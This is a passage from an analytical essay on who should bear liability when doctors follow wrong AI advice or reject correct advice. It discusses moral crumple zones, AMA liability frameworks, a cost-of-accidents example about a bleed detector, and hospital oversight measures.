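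The interviews don't show which of these happens. They took place in early 2022 at a single health system, before ChatGPT existed, and the doctors were talking about tools that most of them had never used. But some of their comments suggest that advice could affect what doctors do for reasons other than its accuracy. One family doctor said that a computer's warning could help persuade reluctant patients to have more tests. Another described clicking through the alarms and warnings that doctors already receive just to get rid of them. That doctor is presumably responsible for the patients concerned, but evidently still didn't find every warning worth reading.

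Careful reading may also achieve little if the doctor can't act on what she learns. One family doctor complained that a tool might identify a patient at risk of suicide and recommend a counselor when none was available. The warning would add to what the doctor is held responsible for without giving her a way to prevent the death.

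## Is it fair to hold the person responsible, and what could replace it?

Several writers think people who work with automated systems often have to answer for harm they could do little to prevent. They argue that we blame the person who acted last, even when others had more control over what went wrong.

### The person as a crumple zone

Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

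Two of her examples resemble the two errors considered here. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A control panel light suggested the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators relied on the light, and much of the early blame fell on them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots didn't act on repeated stall warnings, but the warning stopped at very low measured speeds and could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, even though lowering the nose was the way to recover.

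The plant operators followed a misleading signal, the pilots ignored a correct one, and bad design contributed to both accidents. But the pilots also made serious mistakes, and two accidents aren't enough to show how often people take blame that belongs to others.

Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", people who absorb the legal blame for failures that others were better placed to prevent. Medical Protection uses the same term in its 2026 paper, which Phillips quotes, and says that a doctor who follows an inappropriate recommendation may become "the obvious target for a damages claim" despite having little control over the software.

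A contract can help produce this result. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause is very easy to write, but it does not make the software safer.

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also thinks the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies shift blame to front-line staff. Oversight does reassure people. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight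 of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports polling in which more adults were open to medical uses of AI if a human did a final review.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews its case. Hospitals could usefully adopt the requirement for evidence. His doubts about human ability apply less well to bleed detection, because radiologists in the comparison described earlier found every bleed that the AI missed. But they read the scans without seeing the AI's result, so a hospital would need evidence that its own staff do as well when that result is already on the screen.

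Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* describes a 2025 argument in JAMA Health Forum by Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a colleague. They think society unrealistically expects physicians to know when to trust an AI and when to override it, and they warn that this could lead to burnout and more errors. Myers compares it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. The comparison is a little unfair, since radiologists only have to judge when a detector is likely to be wrong, not build one. But they can't make that judgment without figures that the hospital and the developer often haven't given them.

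### Why the doctor should still answer

Unlike a car's crumple zone, a doctor can refuse the advice. She can ask a colleague, order another test, or write in her report that the images are unclear. If she has no time to read a scan properly, she can say so instead of signing as if she had. This may be difficult for a junior doctor on a busy night, but it is seldom impossible.

She may also have information that the software lacks. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from a malpractice insurance perspective, gives the examples of a slight hesitation in a patient's voice and a rigid abdomen. It concludes that the practitioner remains solely responsible for the outcome. That doesn't follow, because knowing the patient gives her no control over how the developer tested its software. The argument is also weaker for a radiologist who reads scans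 from another city than for a family doctor who examines the patient.

Professional duties provide a stronger reason to hold the person responsible, because a profession that insists on making the final decision cannot reasonably disclaim all responsibility for it. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight, as TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports. A framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect the patient's goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

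Legal protection might also make doctors careless. In the Chinese trial described earlier, physicians who believed that responsibility was shared equally were much more overconfident than those told nothing. But that trial didn't test legal protection, and doctors have other reasons to be careful, including concern for their patients and their licenses.

Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so the critics overstate the problem if they mean that it requires perfect judgment. But jurors may hold doctors to a stricter standard, and a lawsuit is stressful and expensive even for a doctor who wins.

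The reply depends on the doctor being able to improve on the software. A viewpoint in JAMA predicts that AI alone is likely to provide better care in "cognitive medical functions" than physicians with or without AI. Its authors include the head of an AI health company and a prominent technology investor, so they have an interest in the prediction. If they are right about some task, letting a doctor overrule the software on that task would do more harm than good, and it would be indefensible to keep her in place mainly so that there is someone to sue.

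Whether it is fair to hold her responsible therefore depends on what she could have done with the time and information she had. If she had five minutes for a scan but signed after five seconds, the software's error is a poor excuse. If her employer allowed her only five seconds, the employer bears most of the responsibility.

### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

On October 13, 2026, the AMA released a framework for AI agents, which carry out clinical tasks themselves. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The framework isn't binding, but the principle is good and applies equally well to software that only advises.

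The other framework, which is about liability, gives physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA argues that many aspects of development and deployment are outside a physician's control. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in developers' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In such a clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, so a hospital that signs one might end up paying for a defect that only the developer could have found.

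In November the AMA went further and called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a particular product. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy, adopted on November 9, would also protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation.

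These proposals would protect doctors from liability for both errors, but their effect would depend heavily on how legislators word them. Suppose a radiologist dismisses an AI's correct mark on a scan without looking at the scan, and the patient dies. If the law protects every decision to decline advice, she isn't liable, and neither is the developer, because its software was right, so the family might receive no compensation. Under a narrower law, departing from an AI's advice would not be negligent in itself, but the family could still sue her for not looking at the scan.

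"Used as intended" raises a similar problem when she follows wrong advice. The developer decides what its product is for, and may state that the radiologist must read every scan herself. If she signs without looking, she loses her protection, which seems fair. But a developer could also write instructions that nobody could follow on a busy shift. The AMA would place liability for *defective* products on developers, and a detector that misses five bleeds in 50 may not be defective if the developer advertised that rate. A patient harmed by one of those misses could then have no claim against the doctor or the developer.

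The AMA represents physicians, and it is asking that they keep control of decisions while others pay for more of the mistakes. This doesn't make its arguments wrong, but legislators should notice that its October principle, which ties accountability to authority and control, protects doctors less than its November policy does. The AMA has also criticized the Federation of State Medical Boards for principles that, in its view, make the physician solely liable. Law360 quotes the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld as preferring "shared liability". The criticism confuses two kinds of responsibility, since medical boards can discipline a doctor but don't decide who compensates her patient.

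Medical Protection wants law reform in Britain too, partly because of the gap in product liability for software. It defends doctors, so it would also benefit if developers paid more claims. Phillips accepts that doctors need protection but thinks someone in a hospital's procurement team must owe the patient and the doctor a duty to assess the software. This suggestion is useful because usually neither the patient nor the doctor chose the software.

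Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. They say it is hard to find flaws in a system whose workings they cannot see. That is true, but leaving the monitoring to others would also save them money. Device makers have the opposite interest. Bettelheim reports that their trade group, AdvaMed, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

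The dispute is sharper over AI agents. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI described "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control the agents and answer for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. Under the AMA's October principle, a laboratory that wanted to keep control of an agent would have to accept more of the liability. Software that only advises leaves more control with the hospital and its staff, so the same principle supports a smaller share of liability for the developer.

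### Who should pay?

A speaker from the AMA said that whoever is best placed to manage the risks of poor AI performance should be liable (Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*). The legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the party who could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

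In an invented example, a software update makes a bleed detector miss one type of bleed. Over a year, ten patients across 100 hospitals suffer avoidable injuries costing £200,000 each, or £2 million in total. The developer could have found the fault with £800,000 of extra testing. Each hospital could have found it with £15,000 of its own testing, or £1.5 million across all 100. The radiologists could have caught the bleeds by reading every scan the software cleared much more slowly, which would have cost £5 million in working time. The developer could have prevented the injuries most cheaply. It would be unreasonable to expect the radiologists to take a precaution that cost more than the harm.

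If a radiologist instead dismisses the software's correct mark without looking at it, she is usually the person who could most easily have prevented the error, by looking. But if she has stopped paying attention because most marks are false alarms, adjusting the software may be easier than keeping every radiologist alert.

The table shows who would pay for each error under six proposals. Several of them could be combined.

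| Proposal | She follows wrong advice | She rejects right advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician liability only** | The doctor | The doctor |
| **Hospital liability** | The hospital | The hospital |
| **Developer liability** | The developer | Usually nobody |
| **Shared liability** | Each party pays a share | Mostly the doctor and the hospital |
| **Compulsory insurance for the AI company** | The insurer, if the developer is liable | Usually nobody |
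| **Safe harbor for documented reasoning** | Not the doctor, if she recorded a sound reason | Not the doctor, if she recorded a sound reason |

Clinician liability is simple, and it gives a doctor a reason to take correct warnings seriously. But in the example, the developer would have no direct reason to pay for the tests, because the radiologists would bear the £2 million. The radiologists could in theory offer to pay for the tests, but they don't know about the fault and often don't buy the software.

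A hospital that is liable for both errors has better options. It would pay an average of £20,000 a year for injuries caused by the fault, so spending £15,000 on tests would save it money. The hospitals would save even more if each paid the developer £8,000 extra for properly tested software. Hospital liability also makes it easier for patients to claim, because they don't have to find out whether the radiologist followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Phillips points out that a hospital is usually easier to find than a developer, which may be insolvent or in another country.

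The main danger of hospital liability is that hospitals would protect themselves by pressing doctors to follow every AI warning, since ignoring one looks bad in court. KFF reports that California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. Such a law could limit the pressure if enforced. Hospital liability also doesn't help patients of a doctor who works alone, so her practice or insurer would have to take on the liability instead.

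Developer liability gives developers a direct reason to find the fault, but it could also encourage them to make software that flags too many scans. If a developer pays for missed bleeds but not for correct flags that doctors ignore, it can reduce its liability by making the software more sensitive. Software that flagged every scan would never miss a bleed, but radiologists would soon ignore it. A court or regulator would therefore have to treat excessive false alarms as a fault too.

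The AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. This would help an injured patient when a liable developer has run out of money. It wouldn't have helped in the Alabama case, because insurance only covers harm the developer is liable for, and that developer was not liable. Insurers could encourage developers to improve their software by charging more if it misses more bleeds. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance gives them less reason to make their software safer.

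Many people favor shared liability. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* proposes that developers be responsible for design and performance claims, health systems for local testing and training, and clinicians for using AI appropriately and checking it in proportion to the risk. It also cites a World Health Organization survey in Europe in which only four countries reported having liability standards for AI errors.

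Fixed shares would be a mistake. If the developer, the hospitals and the radiologists in the example each paid a third of the damages, about £667,000, the developer wouldn't spend £800,000 to save that amount. Each hospital would expect to pay only about £6,700 a year, so it wouldn't spend £15,000 on tests, and injuries that were worth preventing would still happen. Shares should depend on who failed to take a reasonable precaution, so that the developer would pay most or all of the damages here. Judges already do something closer to this, but it takes evidence and argument, and a patient shouldn't have to wait while the shares are decided.

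A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. One version would protect a doctor who recorded her reasons when she followed or rejected the AI's advice. It would treat both kinds of error alike and give her less reason to order tests only to avoid a lawsuit. But doctors can invent reasons. In the think-aloud study described earlier, some physicians confidently dismissed an AI's advice with explanations that didn't fit the evidence. The protection should therefore require a reason that a competent colleague would accept. That is close to the ordinary standard of care, so the safe harbor would mainly help her prove what she had been thinking. Because the rule would shield the doctor, an injured patient would also need someone else to claim compensation from.

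The best arrangement for most hospital patients seems to be for the hospital to compensate them whether the doctor was wrong to follow the AI's advice or wrong to reject it. The hospital would then recover what it could from a developer at fault. Doctors would still answer to their employers and licensing boards for carelessness. This would work badly if contracts prevented hospitals from recovering anything from developers, so the AMA is right to object to one-sided indemnification clauses.

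### Giving people the control they answer for

Moving the cost of mistakes to hospitals would not by itself give a radiologist enough time to read scans properly. Suppose 40 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read properly, and the hospital expects her to finish in two hours. She has time to read only 24 properly. The hospital has in effect decided that the other 16 will get less attention, and it should answer for that decision. It could add staff, accept a longer wait, or decide openly which scans can safely receive a shorter check.

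She also needs to know how often the software is wrong. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* recommends showing users how confident an algorithm is in its output. This helps only if the confidence is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten results labelled "90% confident" are right. The hospital should also give her separate error rates for flags and all-clears, measured on its own patients, and tell her which kinds of bleed the software tends to miss. Her patients benefit from these figures first, and jurors may later take an interest in them.

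Becker's Hospital Review suggests logging each override of the software with a brief rationale. But requiring notes only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the software and might encourage over-reliance. In the earlier example, the doctor and the software disagreed on 144 of 1,000 scans. At half a minute each, the notes would take 72 minutes, enough time to read 14 more scans. Bizcommunity advises doctors to record why they agreed as well, but writing notes on all 1,000 scans would take over eight hours. A hospital could instead ask for reasons on all disagreements and a random sample of agreements, and allow time for writing them.

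The hospital must then look at the results. Suppose an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so that it misses ten bleeds in 1,000 scans instead of five. A radiologist who reads a few hundred scans a month is unlikely to notice, but a hospital that has someone reread a sample of the scans might. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), hospitals were the only ones overseeing the use of the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases, because the FDA had not cleared it.

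To find out what went wrong in a case, the hospital also needs to know which software version was running and what it showed the radiologist. Cognizant notes that the EU's AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Patients often have years to bring a claim, so hospitals should keep these logs for much longer. Hospitals should also report misses to the developer, which can compare results from many hospitals and may recognize a fault that would look like chance at a single hospital.
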